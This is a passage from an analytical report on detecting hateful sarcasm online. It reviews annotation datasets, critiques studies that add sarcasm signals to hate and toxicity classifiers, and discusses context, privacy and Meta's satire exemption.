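*EPIC* (Frenda, Pedrani and colleagues, 2023) contains 3,000 pairs of a post and a reply from Twitter and Reddit, 600 each from Australia, Britain, India, Ireland and the United States. Seventy-four people from the same countries judged whether the replies were ironic. Each reply received nearly five judgements on average, and the dataset keeps them all. Annotators disagreed on two thirds of the replies. A majority vote gives 649 ironic replies, 2,118 non-ironic ones and 233 ties.

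Annotators also disagree about hate speech and abuse. *Perspectives in Play* (2025) reports some disagreement on 69% of the texts in a collection of hate speech from the social network Gab and 46% of those in a collection of abusive language. These texts had only about three judgements each, and disagreement is less likely among three people than among five.

In EPIC, majority labels matched the answers of some groups of annotators better than others. The average kappa between an annotator's answers and the majority label was 0.49 for those who identified as White and 0.41 for those who identified as Asian. It was 0.50 for Irish annotators and 0.41 for Indian annotators, a difference just short of statistical significance. Frenda, Pedrani and colleagues conclude that majority labels hide the perspective of some groups. The evidence for any particular group is modest, because there were 74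 annotators and six ways of grouping them.

They also trained a separate BERT model on each group's labels and compared the models' decisions on the same replies. Models for different countries agreed on 88% to 97% of the replies, but models for different generations agreed on only 71% to 87%. The lowest figures involve the oldest generation, which had three annotators and 441 labelled replies. Without that generation, the range is 79% to 87%, so age still made more difference than country. However, models trained on two random groups of people would also disagree somewhat, and EPIC includes no such comparison.

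*MultiPICo* (Casola, Frenda and colleagues, 2024) made that comparison on a larger scale, with 506 annotators and 18,778 post-reply pairs in nine languages. Its polarisation index is high when each group agrees internally but the annotators as a whole do not. Agreement is 1 for a unanimous vote and 0 for an even split. The index is the groups' average agreement multiplied by 1 minus the overall agreement. If two men call a reply ironic and two women don't, each group's agreement is 1 and the overall agreement is 0, so the index is 1. If all four call it ironic, the index is 0.

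Small groups can look polarised by chance, so Casola and colleagues also calculated the index for random groups of the same sizes. In English, grouping people by generation gave an average of 0.25, compared with 0.21 for random groups. Grouping them by nationality gave 0.26, compared with 0.25. The index for generations was at least 12% higher than for random groups in seven of the nine languages, but not noticeably higher in Dutch or Hindi. Since random groups disagree nearly as much as real ones, most disagreement about irony seems to be between individuals.

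Annotators' nationality mattered more for some replies than for others. Casola and colleagues looked at replies that most annotators from one country had called ironic and measured how far those annotators differed from everyone else. For Indian annotators, this difference index was 0.50 on Indian replies and 0.35 to 0.39 on replies from the other four countries. Indian replies also scored 0.42 to 0.46 for British, Irish and Australian annotators, so the high score for Indian annotators may be partly due to the replies themselves.

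Yes-or-no labels lose information even before raters' answers are combined. In the Conversational Sarcasm Corpus, described in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025), four to six people rate how sarcastic a response is on a scale from 1 to 6. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) converts these ratings to yes or no by counting 4 and above as sarcastic, so a 4 and a 6 get the same label.

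The latter study also uses HS-Brexit, a set of tweets about Brexit. Three Muslim immigrants in Britain and three other people judged every tweet for hate speech. If the three immigrants call a tweet hateful and the others don't, the vote is a tie, so researchers who drop ties would lose the tweets on which the two groups differ most. The same could happen with hateful sarcasm if its targets recognise an insinuation that others miss.

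### Collecting posts by hashtag, keyword or volunteer

Hateful sarcasm is rare, so researchers seldom find enough of it in a random sample. They search for likely posts instead, and each search method covers some combinations of hate and sarcasm better than others.

Many researchers collect tweets with a hashtag such as #sarcasm, or Reddit comments that end in "/s", a marker for sarcasm. This needs no annotators, so the datasets can be very large. According to the review *Computational Sarcasm Analysis on Social Media* (Kader, Nujat and colleagues, 2022), the Self-Annotated Reddit Corpus contains 1.3 million sarcastic comments and 532 million others.

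About 0.24% of the Reddit comments are tagged as sarcastic. In the *Globe and Mail* collection, annotators marked 4.3% of the comments as sarcastic. If the rate on Reddit is similar, about 17 of every 18 sarcastic comments have no tag and count as non-sarcastic. Only about 4% of the non-sarcastic examples would then be wrong. The missing tags matter more for the sarcastic examples, because people who add a tag may write differently from those who don't. None of the 777 sarcastic tweets in iSarcasm had one of the usual hashtags.

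In a collection of tweets from 2013, half of the tweets originally contained #sarcasm or #sarcastic, and annotators judged all the tweets with these tags removed. Oprea and Magdy could still retrieve 831 of the tagged tweets, and found that the annotators had labeled 486 (58%) of them not sarcastic. A few may have been about sarcasm, as in "#sarcasm annoys me!" Others were probably too ambiguous to understand without the tag, which would explain why their authors had added it. A detector trained on the tweets without their tags lacks this clue.

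Some researchers look for replies such as "I was being sarcastic" and label the earlier comment as sarcastic. Abu Farha and colleagues point out that this method favours sarcasm that needed clarification.

None of these methods records whether a post is hateful, and they probably collect little hateful sarcasm. People who use irony to disguise hostility want to be able to deny the hostility, so they are unlikely to tag their posts as sarcastic. Volunteers who submit their own tweets, as in iSarcasm, are also unlikely to choose their most hateful ones.

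Hate speech datasets are usually built by searching for posts that contain listed abusive terms. *Latent Hatred* (ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues, 2021) compared twelve English datasets by the share of their hateful posts that contain profanity. The share was 70% and 74% in two large Twitter collections that started from lists of abusive or offensive terms, and 28% in a random sample from Gab. Searching for abusive words finds literal hate but misses mock praise and mock sympathy, which typically contain no such words. The harmless posts in these collections are also unusual, since many were included only because they contain a listed term. They would include friendly insults but not a polite joke about a bakery's opening hours.

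| Source of posts | Neither hateful nor sarcastic | Benign sarcasm | Literal hate | Hateful sarcasm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm hashtags | Many | Many, mostly of the kind people tag | No label, probably few | No label, probably few |
| Abusive keywords | Many, with a listed term | No label, mostly friendly insults | Many | Few |
| Authors' own submissions | Many | Many | Probably almost none | Probably almost none |
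| Known hate accounts | Many, from the same accounts | No label | Many, mostly indirect | Some |

The bottom row describes the Implicit Hate Corpus, which ElSherief and colleagues built. The post about loving white people that the *ToXCL* system missed comes from this dataset.

### The Implicit Hate Corpus

ElSherief and colleagues wanted examples of hate speech without slurs or open insults. They took the eight largest ideological clusters from a 2019 list of US hate groups by the Southern Poverty Law Center, which monitors extremism. These included white nationalist, anti-Muslim and Ku Klux Klan groups. From each cluster they chose the three Twitter accounts with the most followers, then collected all 4.7 million tweets those accounts posted from 2015 to 2017.

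The researchers first kept only tweets that contained at least one of the 25 words most characteristic of each ideology, then removed openly abusive tweets using a classifier called HateSonar and two lists of swear words and hate terms. Only 3.2% of the hateful posts in the finished corpus contain profanity.

Three crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, labelled each tweet as explicit hate, implicit hate or not hateful. All three agreed on 46% of the tweets, and at least two agreed on 95%. By majority label, 933 tweets were explicit hate, 4,909 were implicit hate and 13,291 were not hateful.

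ElSherief and colleagues then sorted the implicit hate into six categories: white grievance, incitement, inferiority, irony, stereotypes and threats. Crowdworkers agreed less than 30% of the time, so the researchers trained three research assistants over seven rounds of practice. The assistants' overall agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.61 on a first batch of 150 tweets and 0.55 on another batch halfway through. Irony had the lowest agreement of any category, at 0.40 and 0.31. Each assistant labelled a separate share of the remaining tweets alone, so most of the irony labels reflect one person's judgement.

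The assistants also rejected some of the crowdworkers' labels. ElSherief and colleagues removed the 756 tweets that the assistants marked as not hateful, which left 4,153 tweets of implicit hate. Only 134 of these (3%) were in the irony category.

That was too few to train a classifier, so the researchers looked for more by training BERT on the 4,153 tweets and running it on another 364,300 from the same accounts. They took 1,800 tweets at random from those that BERT assigned to each of the three rarest categories, irony, inferiority and threats. They added posts from two other hate speech collections, and the assistants labelled all the new material. This raised the number of ironic tweets to 797, with 663 (83%) coming from the expansion.

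Many of the added tweets are probably easier than the original ones, because a classifier had already flagged them. ElSherief and colleagues acknowledge this risk, which may explain why their best BERT model mistook a surprisingly low 9% of the ironic tweets for harmless ones, compared with 36% of the incitement tweets. The four encoders in the Turkish test missed 60% to 71% of hateful sarcasm. The 9% is therefore weak evidence that encoders handle hateful irony well.

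ElSherief and colleagues also read 100 of the tweets that the model had missed and attributed 15 to irony, including "hey kids, wanna replace white people". Based on the categories' sizes and miss rates, only about 5 of every 100 misses should come from the irony category. Each tweet has only one label, so many ironic tweets must be in other categories. For example, a rhetorical question that spreads a stereotype could be labeled as either irony or a stereotype.

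The larger limitation is that the corpus labels irony only in hateful tweets, not in its 13,291 harmless ones, so it can't be used to test whether a detector flags benign sarcasm. Even if the harmless tweets had irony labels, they come from the accounts of hate groups and would be weak evidence of how other people joke. Those accounts will rarely repeat a racist claim to ridicule it, as other commenters might. Classifiers trained on the corpus were also oversensitive to group names such as "Jew" and "Black".

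ElSherief and colleagues tested how well two existing detectors could tell implicit hate from harmless tweets. Perspective API had an F1 of 0.55, hardly better than the roughly 0.53 that flagging every tweet would have given. Its precision, recall and accuracy imply that it caught 61% of the implicit hate and flagged about 35% of the harmless tweets. HateSonar had an F1 of 0.44. Both scores are partly a result of how the researchers built the corpus, because they had used HateSonar to filter out abusive tweets and had removed the openly abusive tweets that Perspective API was best at recognising. The scores show how the detectors perform on hate that avoids abusive words, which is a much harder test than ordinary comments.

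### What a usable dataset needs

Every text needs both a hate label and a sarcasm label. The Turkish test set has both, as do the 1,740 tweets about Roma, immigrants and Muslims in the Italian collection. Adding the second label mainly takes annotators' time. To label irony in the harmless tweets too, ElSherief and colleagues' assistants would have had to read another 13,291 tweets, nearly three times the number they read in the first round. The team had already spent $15,000 on labelling and says the assistants worked separately because of its budget.

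Annotators and detectors also need the surrounding conversation. EPIC and MultiPICo include the post that each reply answers, and the Conversational Sarcasm Corpus gives the situation for each response. In *Sarcasm Detection on Reddit Using Classical Machine Learning and Feature Engineering*, Karmaker (2025) deliberately left out such context and trained four simple classifiers on Reddit replies alone. Half of the replies were sarcastic, and the best classifier was right 56.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The classifiers relied on word frequencies and punctuation, so a modern model would probably do better, but a reply such as "Great job." is ambiguous to anyone who hasn't seen what it answers.

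Including context in a dataset can compromise privacy. Abu Farha and colleagues note that a conversation includes texts by people who may not have agreed to share them, and that details about an author could identify them. Publishing only the identifiers of tweets gives people more control, since deleted tweets also disappear from the dataset, but the dataset then shrinks. Oprea and Magdy could retrieve 1,832 of the 3,200 tweets in the 2013 collection. *Exploring Author Context for Detecting Intended vs Perceived Sarcasm* (2019) also required each author's earlier tweets, which left only 701 available.

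Author labels are useful, ideally alongside readers' labels for the same text, but they are slow to collect. Oprea and Magdy got no usable responses from one crowdsourcing site, and Amazon Mechanical Turk stopped their survey because asking for links to personal tweets broke its rules. Researchers will rarely be able to ask a hateful post's author, and an author who answers may have reason to claim that the post was a joke.

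Researchers can easily keep every annotator's judgement, but they need enough annotators for the judgements to be informative. MultiPICo required 94,342 judgements for its 18,778 pairs, at an estimated £9 an hour. Casola and colleagues tried to recruit equal numbers from each country but couldn't find enough Arabic speakers in the five countries they wanted. They had only 13 people from the oldest generation across all nine languages, too few to say much about how older readers understand irony.

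Realistic proportions are the requirement that takes the most labeling. Tonneau and colleagues found that 0.29% of tweets were hateful. If 3% of hateful tweets were ironic, as in the Implicit Hate Corpus before its expansion, researchers would have to label more than a million random tweets to find 100 examples of hateful irony. Most dataset creators therefore choose the proportions themselves. *IISERB Brains at SemEval 2022 Task 6* (2022), a paper by one of the teams in the 2022 competition, reports that sarcastic tweets made up 25% of the English training data. They made up 14% of the test set.

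Two samples can replace one enormous one. A targeted sample with enough texts in all four cells gives the detector's recall and false-positive rate on sarcastic and non-sarcastic text. A random sample from the platform gives the share of texts in each cell, and researchers can combine the two to estimate precision, as in the earlier calculation for 10,000 sarcastic posts. The random sample can be much smaller than a million because it only has to give rough shares. The combined estimate works only if the targeted texts are about as difficult for the detector as those on the platform. Posts that a classifier picked out may be too easy, and posts from threads chosen for their hostility may be too hard. Researchers should therefore also check some of the random sample by hand to see whether the detector makes the same kinds of error there.

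## Making detectors aware of sarcasm and context

Detectors tend to take friendly words and insults literally, so an obvious fix is to add information about sarcasm to their training or input. Some researchers train a model on hate and sarcasm, together or in sequence. Others feed a sarcasm detector's score into a toxicity classifier, prompt a large language model to explain a comment before judging it, or include the surrounding conversation in the detector's input. Several of the published gains shrink, or have another possible cause, in like-for-like comparisons.

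### Learning hate and sarcasm together

Frenda, Patti and Rosso (2022), in *Killing me softly*, used 8,261 Italian training tweets about immigrants, Muslims and Roma. Annotators had marked 3,035 as hateful and 1,111 as sarcastic.

The method, multi-task learning, trains one encoder on two tasks. The encoder turns a tweet into a list of numbers, which goes to two small output layers. One layer estimates the chance of hate speech and the other the chance of sarcasm. During training, mistakes on either task adjust the shared encoder, so the hate speech layer can use what the encoder learns about sarcasm. On new tweets, the detector uses only the hate speech output.

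The researchers tried this with three Italian encoders. AlBERTo was trained on tweets, ItBERT on Wikipedia and other texts, and ItBERT XXL on the same texts plus a much larger collection. They tested the models on 1,263 tweets and 500 newspaper headlines about immigrants. The table gives the macro-F1 for detecting hate speech.

| | Tweets, hate only | Tweets, with irony | Tweets, with sarcasm | Headlines, hate only | Headlines, with irony | Headlines, with sarcasm |
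|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlBERTo | 0.753 | 0.748 | 0.780 | 0.624 | 0.600 | 0.616 |
| ItBERT | 0.766 | 0.781 | 0.746 | 0.674 | 0.585 | 0.571 |
| ItBERT XXL | 0.788 | 0.778 | 0.789 | 0.540 | 0.598 | 0.676 |

On tweets, learning sarcasm raised AlBERTo's score by 0.027, lowered ItBERT's by 0.020 and left ItBERT XXL's almost unchanged, for an average gain of 0.003. With 1,263 test tweets, chance could move each score by about 0.02 in either direction.

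Frenda, Patti and Rosso nevertheless conclude that awareness of sarcasm helps to detect hate speech in both tweets and headlines. They measured the gain against a much simpler program that counts words and short strings of letters. On tweets, ItBERT XXL scores 9.4% above that program with sarcasm awareness and 9.3% above it without, so nearly all of the gain comes from the encoder.

Scores on the headlines vary far more. Learning sarcasm raised ItBERT XXL's score by 0.136 and lowered ItBERT's by 0.103. Only 21 of the 500 headlines are sarcastic, too few to explain changes of that size even if the models had got all of them right. A more likely cause is that all the training texts were tweets, so small differences in training had unpredictable effects on headlines. The best headline scores with and without learning sarcasm are nearly the same (0.676 and 0.674).

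In *Sarcasm and Implicitness in Abusive Language Detection*, a summary of her doctoral thesis, Frenda (2023) reports that the same approach gave a larger, statistically significant improvement of 33%, mostly on tweets. She doesn't name the baseline in the summary. It can't be the word-counting program, because a 33% gain over its score of 0.721 would mean a macro-F1 of 0.96. Her significance test resamples the test results, so it shows whether a difference would probably hold for other test tweets, but not whether it would hold after another training run. The disagreement among the three encoders suggests that variation between training runs is the bigger risk.

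Sarcasm may be more useful alongside other cues. *Integrating implicit and explicit linguistic phenomena via multi-task learning*, a study of offensive language, trained a model jointly on several related labels, including sarcasm and mockery, insults, emotions and the target of the remark. The combination improved detection, but the result does not show how much of the improvement came from sarcasm.

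### A sarcasm score as an extra input

Guo and Gauch (2024), in *Using Sarcasm to Improve Cyberbullying Detection*, started from a list of errors. They trained three BERT-type classifiers on posts from Twitter, YouTube and a public collection on the data-sharing site Kaggle, and noticed that many of the misclassified posts seemed sarcastic. They then built a detector that works in three steps:

1. HateBERT, a version of BERT trained further on banned Reddit comments, judges whether the post is bullying.
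2. A separate sarcasm detector, which the researchers did not retrain, gives the post a sarcasm score.
3. A small neural network takes both results, together with BERT's numerical representation of the post, and makes the final decision.

They also ran an ablation to see what the sarcasm score contributed, giving the small network everything except that score.

| | F1, HateBERT alone | F1, network without sarcasm score | F1, network with sarcasm score | Accuracy, HateBERT alone | Accuracy, network without sarcasm score | Accuracy, network with sarcasm score |
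|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 0.885 | 0.882 | 0.937 | 0.873 | 0.871 | 0.924 |
| YouTube | 0.816 | 0.818 | 0.891 | 0.803 | 0.805 | 0.859 |
| Kaggle | 0.797 | 0.800 | 0.808 | 0.771 | 0.769 | 0.813 |

The network without the sarcasm score did no better than HateBERT alone, so the improvement came from the score. Its effect on F1 was large for Twitter and YouTube but only 0.008 for Kaggle. Accuracy rose by four to six percentage points on all three datasets.

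These figures are hard to interpret. Only 12% of the YouTube comments are bullying, so a program that let every comment through would be right 88% of the time, more often than the detector with the sarcasm score (86%). The F1 scores are also too high to be for the bullying class. With so few bullying comments, a detector that makes errors on 14% of all comments can't have an F1 for bullying above about 0.63, even if every error is a false alarm. Guo and Gauch report 0.891 and don't say which class it refers to. They also don't report false positives and false negatives separately, so the sarcasm score may have reduced one kind of error more than the other.

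The examples they list raise a further doubt. All three classifiers let through the following tweets, which annotators had labelled as bullying:

- Someone who monitors the harassment campaign known as GamerGate reports that a man has briefly become its main target, and adds "Congrats?"
- Someone complains that a tenth of the Facebook posts they read that day came from people looking for work, although unemployment was supposed to be improving.
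- Someone dreamed of "being harassed by the girls who bullied me in high school" and adds that they feel great about themselves today.

None of these writers is bullying anyone. The first reports abuse and the third has suffered it. The tweets contain sarcasm, but the classifiers were probably right and the labels wrong.

Annotators made the opposite mistake with one of the listed false positives, labelling it harmless although it mocks other people's looks. Its writer muses that some people may be "too pig-faced" to find a sexual partner and resent women who can. In another false positive, the writer swears at a video game their team has just won, with no obvious sarcasm. In four of the six examples, then, the detector seems to have been right. If such labels are common, a sarcasm score could raise accuracy by teaching the detector to flag victims who joke about being bullied.

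It is also unclear what the score measures. The sarcasm detector was right on 83% of a balanced set of 10,000 tweets, but Guo and Gauch did not test it on the bullying data, where they often disagreed with its output. They accept that it may be detecting some other feature that is associated with bullying. Hostility is an obvious candidate, since Frenda and colleagues found that irony detectors tend to mistake plain anger for irony. A useful control would replace the sarcasm score with an anger detector's score and check whether the gain remains.

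### Training on sarcasm first

Hate speech datasets are small and sarcasm datasets are large, so Cabrera, Lei and Ortega (2025), in *Transfer Learning via Lexical Relatedness*, trained a model on sarcasm before hate speech, hoping it would learn to recognise indirect wording. Their model leaves BERT mostly unchanged and adds layers that read the text in both directions.

The training had three stages. The model first learned to recognise sarcasm from 104,161 Reddit comments, each shown with the comment it replied to. It then learned from 21,480 tweets in the Implicit Hate Corpus, and finally from ETHOS, a set of 998 comments labelled for hate speech. The researchers used 40% of ETHOS for training and tested on the rest. F1 was 0.816, compared with 0.756 without the first two stages.

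Based on the sample sizes in the paper, the model with sarcasm training was trained on 126,639 texts, the total of all three datasets, and the other model on 998. The larger training set included thousands of tweets with hate speech labels that were missing from the smaller one, and these tweets could explain the whole gain. A fair test would compare the full training sequence with one that skips only the Reddit comments.

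Cabrera and colleagues come closer to this by comparing the model with and without sarcasm training on the Implicit Hate Corpus itself. They report precision and recall, from which the numbers of false positives and false negatives can be calculated in the same way as for the Turkish test.

| For every 1,000 hateful texts | Missed, without sarcasm training | Missed, with it | False alarms, without it | False alarms, with it |
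|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETHOS | 231 | 134 | 279 | 257 |
| Implicit Hate Corpus, all hate | 274 | 270 | 434 | 360 |
| Implicit Hate Corpus, implicit hate only | 271 | 339 | 717 | 456 |

On implicit hate, which the method was meant to catch, sarcasm training removed 261 false alarms but added 68 misses. The AUC, which measures how well the model ranks hateful posts above others, rose only from 0.694 to 0.699. The model became less likely to flag posts but only slightly better at telling hateful ones from harmless ones. Some platforms may prefer this trade, but a model that had learned to see through sarcasm should miss fewer hateful posts.

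The paper's abstract mentions the gain in precision on implicit hate but not the loss of recall. It gives the gain as 7.8 points, which is the difference between two test sets. In the paper's own results, sarcasm training raises precision by 8.8 points. The paper reports an F1 for implicit hate of 0.596 both with and without sarcasm training, but the precision and recall it reports with the training would give 0.625.

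The choice of Reddit comments may help explain why the model became cautious. Cabrera and colleagues kept only comments with more than ten upvotes and no downvotes, partly to get language that was ambiguous but not hateful, so the model learned sarcasm mostly from jokes that people liked. Some of the labels are also doubtful. The model classified "You've yet to meet my university's dining" as sarcastic, which seems right, but the dataset labels it sincere, perhaps because its author added no sarcasm tag.

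The researchers also plotted the model's internal representations of Reddit sarcasm and ETHOS hate speech to check whether it confuses the two, and found two separate clusters. But the datasets come from different sources and differ in many ways besides sarcasm, so a model could separate them without recognizing sarcasm or hate. Comparing benign and hateful sarcasm about the same group would have been a harder test.

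### Knowing that a comment is sarcastic

The methods so far are based on the assumption that a detector will classify harm more accurately if it has information about sarcasm. The three-word classifier from earlier in the report can be used to test this. It starts at −2, adds 3 for "idiot", subtracts 1 each for "wonderful" and "love", and flags any comment with a sum above 0. Suppose the newspaper adds the output of a perfect sarcasm detector as an input, which is 1 for sarcastic comments and 0 for all others, and gives it a weight. All the comments below are sarcastic.

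| Comment | Right decision | Sum, no sarcasm input | Sum, weight +5 | Sum, weight −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Wonderful. I love how the Norlanders managed to open before noon." | Flag | −4 | 1 | −6 |
| "Wonderful. I love how the Norlander bakery shuts before I finish work." | Let through | −4 | 1 | −6 |
| "Sure, I'm the idiot for reading the manual." | Let through | 1 | 6 | −1 |

With a positive weight, the classifier catches the sneer at Norlanders, but it also flags the complaint about opening hours and gives the joke about the manual an even higher abuse score. With a negative weight, it flags neither the joke nor the complaint, but it misses the sneer by a wider margin. Any weight shifts the scores of all sarcastic comments by the same amount, so their order relative to one another does not change. The input works like a separate threshold for sarcastic comments, with the usual trade-off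 between misses and false alarms.

A neural network like the one Guo and Gauch used can combine inputs, so it might learn to reverse the meaning of friendly and hostile words whenever a comment is sarcastic. In the toy classifier, "wonderful" and "love" would then add 1 each and "idiot" would subtract 3. The joke about the manual falls to −5, so the classifier correctly lets it through. But the two remarks that begin with "Wonderful" both come to exactly 0. The reversal correctly shows that both writers are displeased, but even a perfect sarcasm detector can't show that one is displeased with a shop's hours and the other with a people.

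In real data, the sarcasm label is a weak indicator of harm. Frenda, Patti and Rosso report a Yule's Q of 0.24 between sarcasm and hate speech in their tweet collection, which means that the odds of hate speech were about 1.6 times as high for sarcastic tweets as for the others. In the training set, this implies that about 47% of sarcastic tweets were hateful, compared with 35% of the rest. More than half of the sarcastic tweets were therefore not hateful, even though the collection was about three groups that attract a lot of hostility.

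Mutual information expresses the same point as a single number, the amount by which knowing one label reduces uncertainty about another. If a share *p* of tweets is hateful, the uncertainty about whether a random tweet is hateful is −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits, which is 1 when half the tweets are hateful and 0 when all or none are. For the Italian training tweets, 37% of which are hateful, it is 0.949 bits. Knowing whether each tweet is sarcastic lowers the average uncertainty to about 0.944 bits, a reduction of about half a percent.

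The stereotype label in the same dataset is much more informative. Its Q with hate speech is 0.80, so the odds of hate speech were nine times as high for tweets that contained a stereotype. By the same calculation, knowing the label removes about 19% of the uncertainty about whether a tweet is hateful. This makes sense because a stereotype is a claim about a group, whereas sarcasm is a way of making a claim. The models with the best results on tweets also learned stereotypes. ItBERT reached 0.808 when it learned hate and stereotypes together and received hand-built features such as lists of offensive words, and the leading team in the original competition reached 0.809 by learning stereotypes. Without the extra features, however, learning stereotypes changed the three encoders' scores by only −0.005 to +0.017, so the label is not enough by itself.

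The link between sarcasm and hate can also change direction between datasets. In the Turkish test set, 47% of sarcastic entries were hateful, compared with 55% of the others. In the Italian headlines, sarcasm had no significant link to hate, but non-sarcastic irony was strongly associated with hate. In the tweets, non-sarcastic irony was associated with harmless text. A detector that learned from one of these collections to treat irony as a sign of hateful or harmless text would apply the wrong rule to another.

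Cabrera and colleagues tried a version of their method that counted implicit hate as sarcasm and explicit hate as non-sarcasm. They trained a model to separate sarcasm from everything else, then tested whether it could recognise hate. It reached 92% precision on the first test set but did much worse on a separate dataset. The researchers dropped this approach, partly because the merged labels made it impossible to say what sarcasm training had contributed.

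A sarcasm signal can therefore lower one type of error and raise the other, and only studies that report both can show this. Cabrera and colleagues report both, and their results on implicit hate show this trade-off. Frenda, Patti and Rosso report only macro-F1, and Guo and Gauch report only F1 and accuracy. None of the three studies counts errors on benign and hateful sarcasm separately. Doing so for the Italian tweets would need no new labelling, because annotators had already labelled every test tweet as hateful or not and marked 239 of the 1,263 as sarcastic.

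### Explaining the comment before judging it

A large language model can follow the instructions Metin and Keküllüoğlu gave their annotators, which were to reconstruct the intended claim and then judge it. For example, it could write "the author thinks the bakery should stay open later" before choosing a label. Unlike a sarcasm score, this sentence provides the information needed to tell the complaint from the sneer.

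In the Turkish test, GPT-4.1 and Llama had to give a short justification with every label, but they still flagged more than half of the benign sarcasm. A model can write a plausible reason for whichever label it has chosen.

Writing the explanation before the label does not guarantee a better reading either. *SMARTER* (2025) trains language models to do this, partly on material that the models generate themselves. In explaining one post from the Implicit Hate Corpus, one version of the system found coded language that disparages people of colour, while others concluded that the post was not hateful. Any of these explanations could look reasonable to a moderator who saw only that one.

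Another example shows the difficulty with sarcasm. The post politely asks for "a couple of grammes" of someone's racial "power", with the name of the race masked. One explanation describes the tone as sarcastic and ironic, but concludes that the writer is implying that minorities are inferior. Asking for power by the gramme treats a racist slogan like a drug, however, and the writer is at least as likely to be ridiculing the slogan. In terms of Sperber and Wilson's account, the model detected the echo but not whose thought was being echoed, and attributed the slogan to the writer.

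Reasoning also can't recover facts that are missing from the text. *Commander-GPT* includes a method that prompts the model to think step by step before answering, which performed poorly on sarcasm that depended on outside context. The study's own system, which divides the task among several models, mistook a sarcastic post about the Women's March for a sincere one. The post combined the march's hashtag with the words "welcome to your first day", and the researchers suspect the system treated the hashtag as a sign of sincerity. The phrase could be a greeting or a jibe at late arrivals depending on who wrote it, which the words alone don't reveal.

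An intermediate step can lose information, as when the model that summarised GitHub discussions left out the sarcasm of an exchange. Prompting a model to explain what the author is implying is less likely to cause this loss than prompting it for a neutral summary, but any error in the first step will carry over to the second.

Researchers could test this remedy directly by running the same model on the same texts with and without the instruction to state the intended meaning first, and counting errors separately for benign sarcasm, hateful sarcasm and the two literal groups. If the instruction mainly makes the model more likely to label any text toxic, the model will catch more hateful sarcasm but also flag more jokes. If it helps the model interpret the remarks correctly, the model will miss less hateful sarcasm and flag fewer jokes.

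### Adding background, the thread or the author's history

Much sarcasm is ambiguous without context, so researchers have also tried giving detectors background information. The easiest source is a language model. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) used one to write background information about each post, then trained a classifier on both. The best version converted the background into numbers and joined them to those for the post. The paper compared this version's decisions with those of a classifier given only the post.

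The background caused both missed detections and false alarms. The classifier caught two short, violent posts, "Fight me, communists" and "Yes kill all Christians", but missed both when the background was added. The researchers suggest that a neutral explanation made the combined text look like a description. Another post warned readers what "becoming a groyper" does to a person's life. Groypers are followers of a far-right movement in the United States. After the system added a long passage that linked groypers with hateful ideologies, the classifier labeled the warning hateful.

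The warning resembles sarcasm that repeats a prejudice to ridicule it, because both mention something hateful to reject it. Background about the hateful thing clarifies the topic but not the author's stance, so it may make the classifier more likely to flag the text. The hostile thread titles in the Turkish test may have had a similar effect.

The conversation is a better source, because it can show what a remark responds to. Cabrera and colleagues gave their model the parent comment during the sarcasm stage for this reason. The platform already has the thread, and using it requires no new information about the author. The main drawbacks are technical. Longer inputs take more computing, and with Perspective API's 501-character limit, a long parent comment could leave no room for the comment being scored.

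An author's earlier posts can show whether a remark is sarcastic when the thread doesn't. If someone who regularly writes about volunteering with refugees posts "Oh good, they've come to help again" under the clean-up photograph, the remark is probably sincere. From someone who regularly complains about refugees, it is probably sarcastic. *Personalized Intended and Perceived Sarcasm Detection on Twitter* (2023) tested this approach on about 35,000 tweets. The researchers summarised each author's past tweets as a list of numbers, known as an author embedding, and compared models that used it with models that used only the tweet's text. They report that combining features of the conversation and the author is important.

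That study is about recognising sarcasm, and a better sarcasm detector may not be a better toxicity detector. Author history is more informative than a sarcasm label because it can suggest what the author believes as well as whether they are joking. That also makes it risky, because a detector with access to it can learn to base its decisions on the person instead of the post. Someone with a record of hostile remarks who makes a harmless joke about a bakery would be more likely to be flagged, and someone with a clean record who sneers would be less likely to be. Two users could post identical words and receive different decisions, which a platform would find hard to explain to the user whose post was flagged.

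The method also intrudes on users' privacy. To interpret one doubtful comment, the platform has to process everything its author has written, including posts about politics, religion or health. It would have to do this for every user in advance, or at least for every user whose comment looks doubtful, and most of them will have done nothing wrong. Reducing the posts to a numerical summary does not remove the problem, because the summary is meant to preserve what is characteristic of the person. The technique also works worst for new accounts, which have no history, and for careful users who delete their old posts and so leave little to analyse.

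A platform could limit the intrusion on privacy by giving the detector the thread around each comment and using the author's history only when a user appeals. A human moderator would then look at a few relevant posts with the user's knowledge, and the detector would not need a profile of anyone.

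## Satire exemptions, the author's intent and the "only joking" defence

A moderator reviewing an appeal about a sarcastic post has to work out what the post means and then apply the platform's rules, which may allow a post that would otherwise count as hate speech if its author was being satirical. Meta, which owns Facebook, offers the best-documented examples because its Oversight Board, set up in 2020 to review disputed decisions, publishes its reasoning. The Board's rulings on individual posts are binding, but Meta can decline its recommendations.

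### What a reviewer has to establish

Facebook's hate speech rules once had an exception for humour. The company removed it after a civil rights audit in July 2020, and later told the Oversight Board that moderators could not apply a definition of "funny" at scale. It kept a narrower exception for satire but left it out of the public rules. The Board's 2021 decision *“Two buttons” meme* gives the company's definition of satire, which covers irony, exaggeration, mockery or absurdity used "with the intent to expose or critique people, behaviors, or opinions", particularly on political, religious or social issues.

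A separate exception covered users who repeated someone else's hate speech to condemn it or raise awareness. Facebook told these users to make their intent clear and added, "If intention is unclear, we may remove content."

After the 2021 decision, Facebook agreed to publish its position on satire, according to Gizmodo's *Facebook Will Clarify Its ‘Satire Exception’ for Moderating Content*. The wording it added allowed satire only if the author was mocking the offending part of the post, or attributing it to someone else to mock or criticise them. A reviewer therefore has to identify the claim that breaks the rules, then decide whose view it is and whether the author rejects it. Sperber and Wilson think any hearer of irony has to do something similar.

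In the earlier example, "Yes, every Norlander is an idiot. That's why my uncle trusts one with his taxes," the second sentence shows that the writer rejects the claim that Norlanders are idiots, so the exemption applies. "Norlanders steal, so naturally the minister wants to give them the keys to the museum" is also satire, but its target is the minister. The joke works only if readers accept that Norlanders steal, so the exemption should not protect it.

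Facebook's public position was less precise. On a page about the 2021 case, Meta (2023) states that it does not allow hate speech "even in the context of satire". That is consistent with a satire exception only if a post that qualifies as satire does not count as hate speech.

### A satirical meme removed and an attack left up

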